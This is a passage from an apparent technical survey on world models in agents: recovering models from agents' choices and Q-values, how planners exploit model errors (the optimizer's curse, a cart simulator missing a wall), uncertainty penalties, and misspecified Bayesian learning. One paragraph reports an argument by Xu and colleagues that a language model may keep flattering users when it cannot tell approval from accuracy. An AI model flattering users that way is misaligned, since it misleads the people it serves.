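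Simple bets of this kind don't determine the probabilities, because an agent could make the same bet whether it thinks the event has a 60% or a 90% chance. To recover the probabilities, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats this for K different chances. This resembles offering the courier many alternatives with different rewards. The average squared error in the recovered probabilities is then at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average regret. With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises this limit to 0.15.

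Nayebi proves that low regret can also require memory. In the town with the maintenance schedule, a courier who doesn't remember the last closure has to make the same bet every day. If the test uses equal numbers of maintenance days and other days, the courier loses half the bets. An agent with low regret on such a test must therefore store something that distinguishes the two kinds of day. But an agent can have low regret without making distinctions that the tests don't check. Nayebi also shows that even a perfect transition table doesn't determine *counterfactuals*, such as whether the ferry would have landed at the east quay on a particular day when the courier took the road.

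### Agents with uneven abilities

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a suboptimal agent chooses its action from the current state and goal alone, no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. Suppose the agent's choice at one step succeeds 95% as often as the best choice. If a goal requires that step 14 times, the agent's chance of success is less than half the best possible, and it keeps falling with more repetitions. The bound from Richens and colleagues guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model from any agent that keeps a fixed failure rate below 1 at unlimited depth, but among agents that choose actions this way, only optimal ones can do so.

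Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They use goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition, and ask the agent to choose between neighbouring counts, such as exactly 4 or exactly 5 closures. For P = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, their bound on the error is about 0.024. An agent can pass for the transitions that matter to a task, such as the login step on a website, and fail for others. However, the tester must already know the true transition probability, because the procedure checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. The result of Khetarpal and colleagues mentioned earlier similarly derives a partial model from success at a limited set of tasks.

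### Tests on trained systems

Networks that perform well on ordinary tests can still have badly wrong implicit models. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always gave valid routes, but the street maps the researchers reconstructed from their outputs included many streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced the network trained on shortest routes to take a detour at about 1% of its turns, only about two thirds of its routes were valid. Training on random routes produced a more accurate map, probably because random routes include turns that a sensible driver would never take.

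In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula was not Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. Predicting orbits doesn't require the law of gravity; Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

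Neither finding contradicts the theorems, which assume success across a wide range of goals or environments. The taxi network failed as soon as conditions changed, so Richens and Everitt's result doesn't imply that it had an accurate model. A high score on one familiar task isn't enough to meet the theorems' assumptions.

Model-free agents with several goals give more encouraging results. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers models from agents that learn *Q-values*, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. A Q-value is an average over the possible next states, so it contains information about their probabilities. Suppose one goal makes landing at the east quay worth 10 and landing at the west quay worth 0. If the courier's Q-value for taking the ferry is 9, it implies a 0.9 probability of landing at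 the east quay. A goal that gives both quays the same value would not help determine where the ferry lands, which is the problem of value equivalence. Adding goals gives more equations for the probabilities, and in a finite environment with random outcomes, the method generally needs as many goals as there are states. If each action has only one possible outcome, one goal is usually enough.

One test of the method used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to move its fingertip to a target. The agents trained on four targets. Their Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the recovered model had an error of 0.00012. The model also predicted the joints' speeds accurately, although the rewards never depended on them directly. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between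 reward and model error.

In a second task, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different goals can learn similar models. But the two models share most of their error, some of which may come from the recovery method rather than from the agents. Both tasks are small and have no randomness, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large environments.

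### Whether the agent uses the model

All these methods show that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices or values, but they don't show that the agent uses one. For example, a courier could carry a book that lists the right flag for every either-or goal. A tester could recover the closure probability from the courier's choices, even though the courier only looks up answers and never considers probabilities. Richens and colleagues accept this point. They claim that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense.

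Their result still limits what an agent can achieve. Whoever wrote the courier's book needed information about the bridge, and so does any training process that produces an equally successful policy. If an environment is too complicated to model accurately, no training method can guarantee success at a wide range of long tasks in it. Older theorems about rational choice, such as Savage's, don't support this conclusion, because they show how to assign beliefs and preferences to an agent whose choices are consistent, but those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that one may even be able to fit a model to an agent that acts purely at random.

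An agent may also know more than its choices show, because it can have a good model but plan badly. Researchers can look for this knowledge in a network's internal activity. To check that the network uses what they find, they can alter that activity as if the world had changed and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this test may be circular, because an agent that adapts correctly to every such change already meets the conditions under which Richens and Everitt prove that an agent has a causal model.

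The Reacher agents show that a network can contain information the agent doesn't use. They had learned values only for four fingertip positions, so they had no policy for reaching a particular joint speed. But Letcher and colleagues trained new policies inside the model recovered from the agents' Q-values, and these were nearly optimal at that goal and others far from the original four.

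## How planning seeks out the model's mistakes

A planner uses a model to predict the value of many plans, then carries out the plan with the highest prediction. Some predictions are too high and others too low, and the highest one is more likely to be too high. Suppose the courier can choose among 100 routes that are all worth exactly 4. The model's estimate for each route is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 6.5, so the courier will earn about 2.5 less than expected.

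Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example (quoted in the entry *Optimizer's curse*), the expected disappointment with three equally good options is 0.85 standard deviations. With 1,000 options, it would be 3.24. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, which Smith and Winkler confirmed in 2007 when they corrected some of their figures.

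The courier loses nothing by choosing among equal routes, but the same effect reduces reward when the model's estimates are more accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose the courier knows that the road is worth 4 and could instead take one of several forest tracks. Each track is really worth 3, and its estimate again has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single track has a 16% chance of looking better than the road. With ten tracks, the chance that at least one looks better is 82%. With 100 it is practically certain, and the best-looking track will have an estimate of about 5.5. Considering more tracks therefore makes the courier more likely to choose one over the better road.

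*SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, relates the planner's overestimate of its chosen plan to that plan's regret, the value lost by not choosing the best plan. If each estimate is right on average, the expected overestimate is at least as large as the expected regret, because the chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's estimate, which on average equals the best plan's true value. With 100 tracks, the overestimate is 2.5 and the regret is 1. In practice, the planner tends to favour plans that the training data don't cover.

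Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods. If the courier believes that the tracks' true values vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule shrinks each estimate's distance from 3 to a fifth of its size. An estimate of 5.5 becomes 3.5, and the courier takes the road. This works only if the courier knows roughly how large the errors are and what a typical track is worth.

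The adjustment assumes that the errors are random noise, but a misspecified model can be systematically wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a decision-maker uses a model to choose a treatment level between 0 and 1. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomised treatments, but it is badly wrong at the level the decision-maker chooses. If the best level is 0.9, the decision-maker follows the model and chooses level 1, where the model predicts 95% of the best possible outcome but the true outcome is zero.

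### A cart and a missing wall

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a *code world model* with a single mistake. A code world model is a program that a language model writes to simulate an environment. A planner uses the program to search for good actions. Developers usually accept such a program if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions.

The environment is a simulated cart on a line. The cart starts near position 0 and can push left or right for 80 steps. Positions below about −6 give a reward of 0.3 per step, and positions above about 12 give 1. A wall blocks the way to the larger reward, and the cart stops immediately if it reaches the wall. The faulty model is the same program without the rule for the wall, so it is exact everywhere except at the wall.

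At each step, the planner tries about 200 action sequences in the model, looking 40 steps ahead. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. In the faulty model, going right earns 8.31 and going left earns 5.70, so the planner drives the cart right, into the wall. At the next step the model again predicts that the cart will pass through the wall, so the planner keeps pushing until the episode ends.

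This happened in all 20 episodes at each of seven wall positions. With the correct model, the same planner went left and earned 17.77 on average. With the faulty model, it earned almost nothing, except when the wall was close enough to the larger reward for the cart to collect a little of it.

The acceptance test consisted of runs with random actions. If a random run has probability r of touching the wall, the probability that N independent runs all miss it is

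(1 − r)ᴺ.

| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss | Chance that 100 runs all miss | Reward with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.00 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 1.1% | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 32% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 79% | 0.94 |

With the wall at 10, developers would need about 1,250 random runs to have a 95% chance of catching the mistake. To check the formula, Aguilar Martín simulated 300 batches of 40 runs with the wall at 8, and two thirds of the batches missed the mistake.

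Lowering the test's permitted error doesn't help, because the faulty model agrees exactly with the environment on any run that misses the wall. The test also rejects harmless models. A model that doubled the cart's drag failed every batch, yet the planner got exactly as much reward with it as with the correct model.

If a model's predictions change smoothly, passing the test by matching 40 runs guarantees that a large error near the starting point is unlikely. But only 1.9% of the 1.3 million steps that the misled planner simulated were in the region this guarantee covers. The guarantee also doesn't apply at the wall, where the cart's speed changes abruptly.

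*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports the same problem in a board game. The model lacked a tie-break rule that decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. It scored perfectly on its test and was right about at least 98% of the positions the planner visited. Yet the planner using this model won only 40.4% of 4,800 games against the same planner with the correct rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the correct rules.

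Aguilar Martín designed the cart and the other simulated environments to show this effect, and all of them are deterministic. The studies therefore don't show how often models of real systems have such gaps. The damage also depends on the planner. A second planner, which concentrates its search around the best plans found so far, performed no worse with the faulty cart model. It almost never simulated a path through the wall, so it never found the false reward. Aguilar Martín warns that such a planner could also miss a real reward at that distance.

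### Whether more data repairs the model

Aguilar Martín also had two language models, GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it, write the simulators. The language models received a description of the cart that left out the wall, along with 40 recorded runs that also served as the acceptance test. With the wall at 8, 20 of 40 independent samples contained no contact with it. All 20 programs written from those samples passed the test and led the planner into the wall.

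When the sample included a contact, the language models wrote the missing rule exactly right in 105 of 111 attempts across the cart and a pendulum with a hard stop. Two of the six failures were makeshift rules that fitted only some of the contacts, and the test rejected them. The other four programs had the right stop plus one that doesn't exist, in a region the sample didn't cover, and they passed the test.

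The repairs stopped working in two dimensions, where the agent moves on a plane with sticky patches that stop it at the edge. In 156 attempts with contacts in the sample, no program had the correct rule. The attempts covered round and square patches, and some had extra guidance and three times the budget. The most common mistake was to replace the patch with a straight boundary.

The data often contained enough information to find the patch. An ordinary least-squares fit of a circle located it in 12 of 20 samples. With contacts from a wider range of directions, the fit succeeded in all 20, but the language model still succeeded in none. When the description stated that the patches were round and gave their centres, the language model found the radius every time, but it could not work out a patch's location and size together. In the main experiment, the test did reject every program written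 from a sample that contained a patch.

Developers can make the test stricter by using fresh runs instead of those the program was fitted to. Of 650 programs that matched their own sample perfectly, 40 failed on a new sample of the same size. But if a program lacks the wall because no run in its sample reached it, fresh runs help only by increasing N, the total number of runs. With the wall at 10, and 40 runs each for writing and testing the program, all 80 runs still miss the wall 82% of the time.

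### Short rollouts and uncertainty penalties

A model's errors can change a planner's actions only if the planner queries the model where it is wrong. One remedy is therefore to limit how far the planner simulates from states the agent has visited. MBPO, a 2019 method, starts its simulated runs, or *rollouts*, from such states and continues them for only a few steps. Errors then have less time to build up, as with the shorter planning horizons discussed earlier.

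In the cart task, a ten-step rollout from the start can't reach the wall at any of the tested positions. It also can't reach either reward, so the agent needs value estimates from real experience to know which way to go. If a rollout starts next to the wall, the faulty model still predicts that the cart will pass through it.

Another approach is to estimate where the model is unreliable, commonly by training an *ensemble*, which is several models that learn from the same data but start from different random parameters. Their predictions tend to be similar where data is plentiful and to differ where it is scarce, so the spread of their predictions can be used to measure uncertainty.

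MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, use such measures in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent has a fixed set of data and can't collect more. MOPO reduces the predicted reward by an amount proportional to the uncertainty. MOReL divides situations into known and unknown. When the agent enters an unknown situation, the model sends it to a dead end with a large negative reward. This resembles Kearns and Singh's partial model, except that their agent could explore the unknown states.

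A penalty gives a guarantee if it is at least as large as the model's error. Let V(a) be the true value of plan a, V̂(a) its predicted value, and u(a) a limit on the difference between them. Suppose the planner chooses the plan a with the highest V̂ − u. For any other plan b,

V(a) ≥ V̂(a) − u(a) ≥ V̂(b) − u(b) ≥ V(b) − 2u(b).

The chosen plan is therefore worse than the best plan by at most twice the best plan's uncertainty. Without the penalty, the loss also depends on the model's error for the chosen plan, and that error could be very large. Subtracting u means valuing each plan at the lowest value the model's uncertainty allows, which is a form of the maximin rule covered later.

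If the courier subtracts two standard deviations from the estimated value of each forest track, the best-looking one falls from 5.5 to 3.5, and the courier takes the road. But a track that is really worth 5 would typically score only 3, so the courier would usually turn it down too.

There is some evidence that these methods work. MOPO and MOReL both did well on the standard simulated-robot tasks of their time. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests *selective planning*, which relies less on a model where its predictions are uncertain. One task is only a toy problem, in which an agent can walk down a hallway to a prize but loses more reward on the way than the prize gives. A planner that ignored the uncertainty of its neural network model sometimes overvalued the walk and lost reward, while the selective planners always stayed away.

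The guarantee fails when the uncertainty measure misses the error, and an ensemble can miss an error that all its members share. When the cart data included no contact with the wall, the language models' programs and a simple linear regression both predicted that the cart would pass through it. An ensemble of such models would show almost no disagreement at the wall, so the penalty there would be close to zero.

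### When uncertainty is a poor guide to risk

A model may also be uncertain about things that aren't dangerous. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested an uncertainty penalty on a simulated robot that must reach a goal in a 10-metre square arena without hitting any of 12 obstacles, four of which move. The robot senses its surroundings with 32 laser beams. At each step, its planner compares 50 ten-step action sequences and chooses the one with the lowest score, which is mainly the predicted distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term.

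Wang kept the model and the planner the same and changed only the risk term. One version penalised the model's uncertainty. Another used the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle, and a third the predicted time until the robot came too close to one. The last used a small neural network trained on about 50,000 steps, each labelled by whether it ended in a collision. Each condition covered the same 200 episodes, and these percentages ended in a collision:

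| Risk term | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06. Wang explains that an obstacle's movements are easy to predict once the robot has seen it, so the model's uncertainty is low there. Uncertainty is higher in open areas where the model has little data. The penalty on uncertainty therefore pushes the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps between obstacles.

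The evidence that the uncertainty penalty caused more collisions is weaker than it looks from the table. If we treat the episodes as independent, the rise from 26% to 34% is less than two standard errors, and Wang reports no significance test. The difference between the penalty and the learned predictor at weight 5 is much clearer. A safer conclusion is that the penalty didn't help and the other signals did.

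The other signals also had an advantage. A planner that knows where the obstacles are can measure the danger of a collision almost directly from distance. The learned predictor needs many examples of past collisions, and collecting them may be unacceptable outside a simulator. Wang limits the claim to environments where the agent sees only part of the state and where costs jump suddenly, as in a collision. According to Wang, uncertainty penalties work better in smoother environments that the agent can fully observe.

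Wang recommends checking a risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it. The check measures how often the signal ranks a collision state as riskier than a safe one, which would happen half the time by chance. Uncertainty scored 60%, the learned predictor 97% and distance 100%. Ranking the three signals by their effect on collisions gives the same order.

### Testing where the planner goes

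More search can't correct the model's errors. *SAFER* splits the planner's loss into a part caused by imperfect search, which more samples remove, and a part caused by the model's errors on the chosen plan and the best plan. Only better data reduces the second part, and the most useful data comes from the places the planner's chosen plans lead to.

The same is true of acceptance tests. With the wall at 10, random runs touch it about once in 400 attempts, but the misled planner hit it in every episode. A single test episode under the planner's control would almost certainly have exposed the mistake. Aguilar Martín demonstrates this with a small game of hidden information, in which a faulty program passed a test of 2,000 random games without an error and then lost every game it played. Replacing one random game with one played by a planner that had the correct rules was enough to make the test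 reject the program.

Once the planner has exposed an error, the agent has to use the new data, usually by retraining on it. Retraining would probably fix the cart's model, since the language models often worked out the wall from a few contacts. It did not work in the board game, where the language models never inferred the missing tie-break rule, even from examples chosen to show it.

The agent can also keep the faulty model but stop trusting it in certain places. Aguilar Martín had the planner compare each prediction with what happened. When a prediction failed, the planner put a "fence" at the position the model had wrongly predicted, and then ignored any reward a simulated path collected after crossing the fence. On the cart and the pendulum, one contact was enough at every setting. With the cart's wall at 2, the average reward rose from almost zero to about 12.8. With the wall at 10,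 it rose only from 0.94 to 3.88, because the cart took 29 steps to reach the wall and then had to go all the way back.

Fences worked less well around the sticky patches. When a fence is very close, it cuts off every simulated path at the first step, so the planner instead chooses the path that gets farthest from the fence. That path leads away from the wall on a line, but on a plane it may lead straight through the patch, so the agent can keep pushing against the same spot. At the most distant setting, the agent stayed stuck against a patch in 7 of 20 episodes. The method also needs at least one real collision before it can help, so it is unsuitable where the first mistake does permanent damage.

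## Learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses

New data can correct a model only if one of the learner's hypotheses fits the data. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that when a Bayesian agent's prior includes the true environment, its predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. The agent may still be wrong about actions it never takes. If the prior excludes the true environment, the agent usually still becomes confident in a false hypothesis.

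### The closest hypothesis

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out which false hypothesis wins. The answer depends on *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts. If an event really happens with probability p and the hypothesis gives it probability q, the relative entropy is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence D is the average gap, per observation, between the logarithmic scores of the truth and the hypothesis. It is zero only if q = p. As observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest D.

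*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) sketches the reason for the case of two hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of each observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. The log odds are therefore a sum with one term per observation, and by the law of large numbers they grow roughly in proportion to the number of observations, n, times the difference between the two values of D. After n observations, the odds in favour of the closer hypothesis are roughly exp(n × difference).

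Suppose the courier considers only two closure rates, 0.1 and 0.9, and initially thinks them equally likely. The true rate is 0.45. The courier hears every evening whether the bridge was open, whichever route the courier took. Each open day multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1 by 9, and each closed day divides them by 9. In 50 typical days the bridge is open on 27.5 days and closed on 22.5, a difference of five days, so the odds reach 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1. The relative entropies give the same result, since D is 0.41 for the rate of 0.1 and 0.63 for 0.9.

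The courier is now almost certain that the bridge is worth 7, and takes it every day. The bridge is actually worth −3.5, so the courier loses 7.5 per trip compared with taking the road. A courier who believed the rate was 0.9, which is further from the truth, would take the road and avoid this loss.

Relative entropy does not depend on rewards. The rate of 0.1 is the closer hypothesis whenever the true rate is below 0.5, but the road is the better route whenever the true rate is above 0.2. This courier therefore settles on the wrong route for every true rate between 0.2 and 0.5. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) objects to such learners because they can average less than a reward they could have had for certain, which for the courier is the 4 from taking the road. It proposes that an agent become more cautious as it sees more evidence that its hypotheses do not explain.

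If the true rate is exactly 0.5, both hypotheses are equally close to it and the posterior never settles. The lead of open days over closed days behaves like a random walk. After 10,000 days the two counts differ by about 80 on average, so the courier is almost always virtually certain of one hypothesis, but which one keeps changing.

Berk's result also assumes that the environment follows a fixed probability distribution. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which no fixed estimate is ever a good approximation: a coin shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. If the bridge opens and closes in runs like these, a courier who considers every fixed closure rate ends up with an estimate that swings between about 1/3 and 2/3. The estimate stays above 0.2, so the courier always takes the road and averages 4. A courier who assumed that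 tomorrow would be like today would average between 6 and 8.

### When actions affect the data

The courier heard about the bridge whichever route they took. Often an agent's actions determine what it observes, so a false belief leads to actions, and the actions produce data that may support or undermine the belief. Esponda and Pouzo define a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* as a resting point of this process. For a single agent, it consists of a policy σ, which takes each action x with probability σ(x), and a belief about which hypothesis is true. It has to meet two conditions:

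- Every action the policy uses has the highest expected reward under the belief.
- The belief gives probability only to hypotheses θ that minimise Σ σ(x) D(x, θ), where D(x, θ) is the relative entropy between the true outcomes of action x and those that θ predicts.

Because of the weights σ(x), a hypothesis has to fit well only where the agent goes. If the second condition required correct beliefs instead, the definition would be that of a Nash equilibrium.

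In one of their examples, a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are really 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 and the high price 20. The seller believes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values at the two prices would require a = 42 and b = 4, which the seller has ruled out. The best-fitting line depends on which prices the seller has been charging:

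| Prices charged so far | Best-fitting a and b | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 | Price that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 | 10 |
| Always 10 | several pairs fit equally well | 54 to 60 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 in 35 cases out of 36 | 40 and 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 | either |

A seller who always charges 2 learns the right sales figure for that price, but their estimated demand line is too flat and overestimates sales at 10. When they try charging 10, they find that sales are poor, and 2 looks better again. Neither price is therefore an equilibrium by itself, and the only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 cases out of 36 and 10 in the other.

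In this equilibrium the seller's revenue averages 66.7, slightly less than the 68 from always charging 2. The model predicts this average exactly, because the best-fitting slope makes the errors in predicted sales, weighted by price, cancel out, and revenue is price times sales. A seller who checked only average revenue would therefore never find the mistake.

A misspecified model can also lead to the best action. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker who chooses how hard to work under a progressive income tax, in which the rate rises with income. If the worker believes that tax is a fixed share of income, the estimated share settles on the average tax rate. This is lower than the rate on additional income, so the worker works too much. If the worker instead believes that tax is a fixed share of income plus a constant, then under Esponda and Pouzo's assumptions the estimated share settles on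 the true average rate on additional income at the chosen level of effort. The worker then chooses the best effort despite being wrong about the tax schedule, because the choice depends only on that rate.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they don't show that it always converges. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) track the share of times the agent has taken each action. In the long run the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that fit best given those shares, so past shares are enough to predict how the shares will change. In some examples the agent switches between actions forever, but the shares still converge. A mixed equilibrium like the seller's then describes how often the agent takes each action, and the agent never has to randomise. In other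 examples the shares never converge.

In environments with states, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a joint distribution over states and actions. According to *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024), Esponda and Pouzo justify this version for finite environments when either the agent keeps visiting the relevant states and actions or the data identify a single best-fitting model.

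A newer result also covers behaviour that never converges. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way of listing every action that could persist. The method starts with all the actions and repeatedly removes any that is not the best choice under any belief that data from the remaining actions could produce, until no more can be removed. Under the theorem's conditions, every action the agent keeps returning to is on the final list. In the seller's case both prices remain, since data from each price make the other look better. Xu and colleagues use this method to argue that a language model may go on flattering its users if it cannot distinguish approval from accuracy. Their argument treats the language model as a learner that fits beliefs to data and then chooses the best action under them, which is a considerable idealisation.

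### Low regret on every hypothesis

Learning theorists often require only that a policy's average regret tend to zero on every hypothesis in a given set as the agent's horizon grows. This is a weaker requirement than full Bayesian updating. It does not ensure that the policy behaves sensibly in environments outside the set, even if the set is broad.

Suppose a stall by the river sells a useless charm for 1, and the courier's hypotheses are all the fixed closure rates. The courier chooses routes by a good learning method but also follows a rule about charms. He buys one every day as long as the bridge has alternated between open and closed since the first day, starting with open, and never buys another after the pattern breaks. Under any fixed closure rate the pattern soon breaks, and the expected total spent on charms is less than 2.2, however long the courier works. Averaged over a long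 life, this is close to zero per day, so the rule passes the test on every hypothesis. But if the bridge does alternate, the courier spends 1 on a useless charm every day forever.

A little noise in the environment would not protect the courier, because the rule could allow exceptions. For instance, the courier might keep buying as long as the bridge has repeated its previous day's state less than a quarter of the time. If the closure rate were fixed, the bridge would repeat its state on at least half of all days in the long run, so the buying would soon stop under this rule too.

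A larger set of hypotheses removes this particular failure. Suppose the courier considers every environment with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. One of these alternates between open and closed, so a courier who buys charms under that pattern now has high regret on it. But the courier could buy charms for as long as the bridge closes on exactly the *square-free* days, those whose number is not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1. The sequence never settles into a repeating cycle, so under any one of these hypotheses the chance that it continues for n days tends to zero as n grows. The odd rule is again almost free on every hypothesis and costs 1 a day if the sequence occurs. (Hypotheses that describe only part of the sequence, such as "the bridge is open every fourth day", can rule out some failures of this kind, as a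 later section explains.)

If the sequence that triggered the rule were random, the courier would be very unlikely to encounter it. But alternation and square-free numbers are simple patterns that a real process could produce, even though every hypothesis assigns them extremely low probability.

### Promises in Morse code

A *Bayes-optimal* agent, which maximises its expected reward under its prior, would not follow these odd rules. Suppose the courier is certain that charms don't affect the bridge, and at least one hypothesis gives every finite record of openings and closures a positive probability. Then leaving out the charm improves any plan that includes buying one, so the Bayes-optimal courier never buys a charm.

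This argument fails if the courier thinks that charms might work. Suppose that the courier loses 10 at each closure, with or without a charm, and that charms have no effect. The courier experiments and finds no connection between charms and closures. Then the openings and closures begin to spell out a message in Morse code: if the courier buys a charm every day until day 1,000, the bridge will stay open for the next 1,000 days. The courier complies, and nothing happens. The next message is that buying charms until day 10,000 will keep the bridge open for 10,000 days, and so on.

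Whether the courier keeps complying depends on the prior. Suppose that for each of these messages the prior contains a fairly probable hypothesis under which that message appears and its promise is kept, while all other hypotheses make the message extremely unlikely. Each broken promise then refutes only the hypothesis under which it would have been kept. When the next message appears, the courier again assigns a probability of at least 1/2 to the new promise being kept.

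On day t, the courier compares the 1 that a charm costs now with a gain of 10 on about day 10t. With a discount factor of γ, the charm looks worthwhile as long as

½ × 10 × γ⁹ᵗ > 1,

which holds until t is about 0.18/(1−γ). This is 18% of the effective horizon, so a courier with a horizon of 100,000 days buys charms for about the first 18,000. More patience doesn't reduce this share.

No mistake has permanent consequences under any of the courier's hypotheses, and the courier would learn to act well if any of them were true. It goes wrong because its prior leaves out an environment in which promises keep turning out to be false.

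Both kinds of example are contrived. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a courier who buys charms whenever the closures alternate. A learner that follows the best policy for whichever hypothesis currently looks plausible would never buy one, since no fixed closure rate makes a charm worth buying. The example shows only that low regret on the hypotheses doesn't rule out such behaviour, so a proof of good behaviour needs some further fact about the learner. The Morse-code prior strongly favours "comply and be rewarded" over "refuse and be rewarded", although both take about equally long to describe. A prior based on simplicity would give them similar weights, and the two promises would roughly cancel.

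But the objection does not apply to the courier with two closure rates or the seller with a straight-line model of demand. Both use standard Bayesian updating, and neither has a prior that singles out strange patterns. Simple models that omit something important are also much more common than priors about Morse code. For practical purposes, these cases are stronger evidence that misspecified learning can go wrong.

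### Universal induction and partial patterns

*Solomonoff induction* is the standard way to make a simplicity prior precise. It assigns weight to every program that could have produced the data so far, with more weight on shorter programs. Lattimore and colleagues proved that a normalised version learns any computable rule that fixes some bits of a sequence, even if the other bits follow no computable pattern. This guarantee holds under misspecification, since the whole sequence may lie outside the set of hypotheses.

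The normalisation is essential. Some programs print the data so far and then never print another bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 for the next bit add up to less than 1. Normalisation rescales them to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues construct a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the previous one, yet the unnormalised probability of the correct even bit never converges to 1, because some probability remains on the sequence ending.

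Lattimore and colleagues' proof of the positive result relies on a lemma they knew only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of the lemma, so they give a new proof for a slightly narrower class of rules. They also answer a question that Lattimore and colleagues had left open about the speed of learning. For a fully computable sequence, the total error is finite and roughly proportional to the length of the sequence's shortest program. Lattimore and colleagues had hoped for a similar bound on selected bits. But even for the rule that every second bit repeats the one before, the total error can be infinite, though the errors tend to zero. If each error is raised to a power above 1, the total is finite, but the known bound grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule.

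Bauwens and Kuznetsov illustrate an infinite total with two people who both see the sun rise every day. One of them also receives daily output from a black box with no known connection to the sun. Both become increasingly confident that the sun will rise tomorrow. But for some outputs, the person with the box could become certain that the sun will fail to rise on some future day. This is a worst case, because such outputs are not computable and have probability zero under every computable distribution.

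A learner can avoid the infinite total by not trying to predict the unrestricted bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a task in which the learner sees an input and must predict its label. However complex the inputs are, a version of universal induction that takes them as given has a total error of at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the length of the shortest program for the labelling rule.

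Lattimore and colleagues also asked whether the normalised predictor can learn noisy rules, such as that every even-numbered bit is 0 with probability 0.8, whatever the odd-numbered bits are. The question is still open for the ordinary predictor, but Kusum answers it for the version that uses a reflective oracle, which lets programs predict one another.

Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that uses the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. With the oracle, a program can compute those forecasts, so this hybrid is one of the predictor's hypotheses. The predictor's logarithmic score can therefore be worse than the hybrid's by only a limited amount. Since the two differ only on the bits that the rule covers, the predictor has to learn the rule. If the rule's description length plus a constant comes to 100 bits, then on average the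 predictor's forecasts on those bits will be off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times. The same argument fails for ordinary Solomonoff induction because no program can compute its forecasts, so the hybrid is not one of its hypotheses.

Kusum uses similar comparisons to prove that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence. If its forecast falls in some range often enough, the observed frequency in those cases ends up in that range too. Misspecified Bayesian learners in general have no such guarantee. For example, the courier with two closure rates ends up forecasting a closure probability of 0.1 every day, although the bridge closes on 45% of days.

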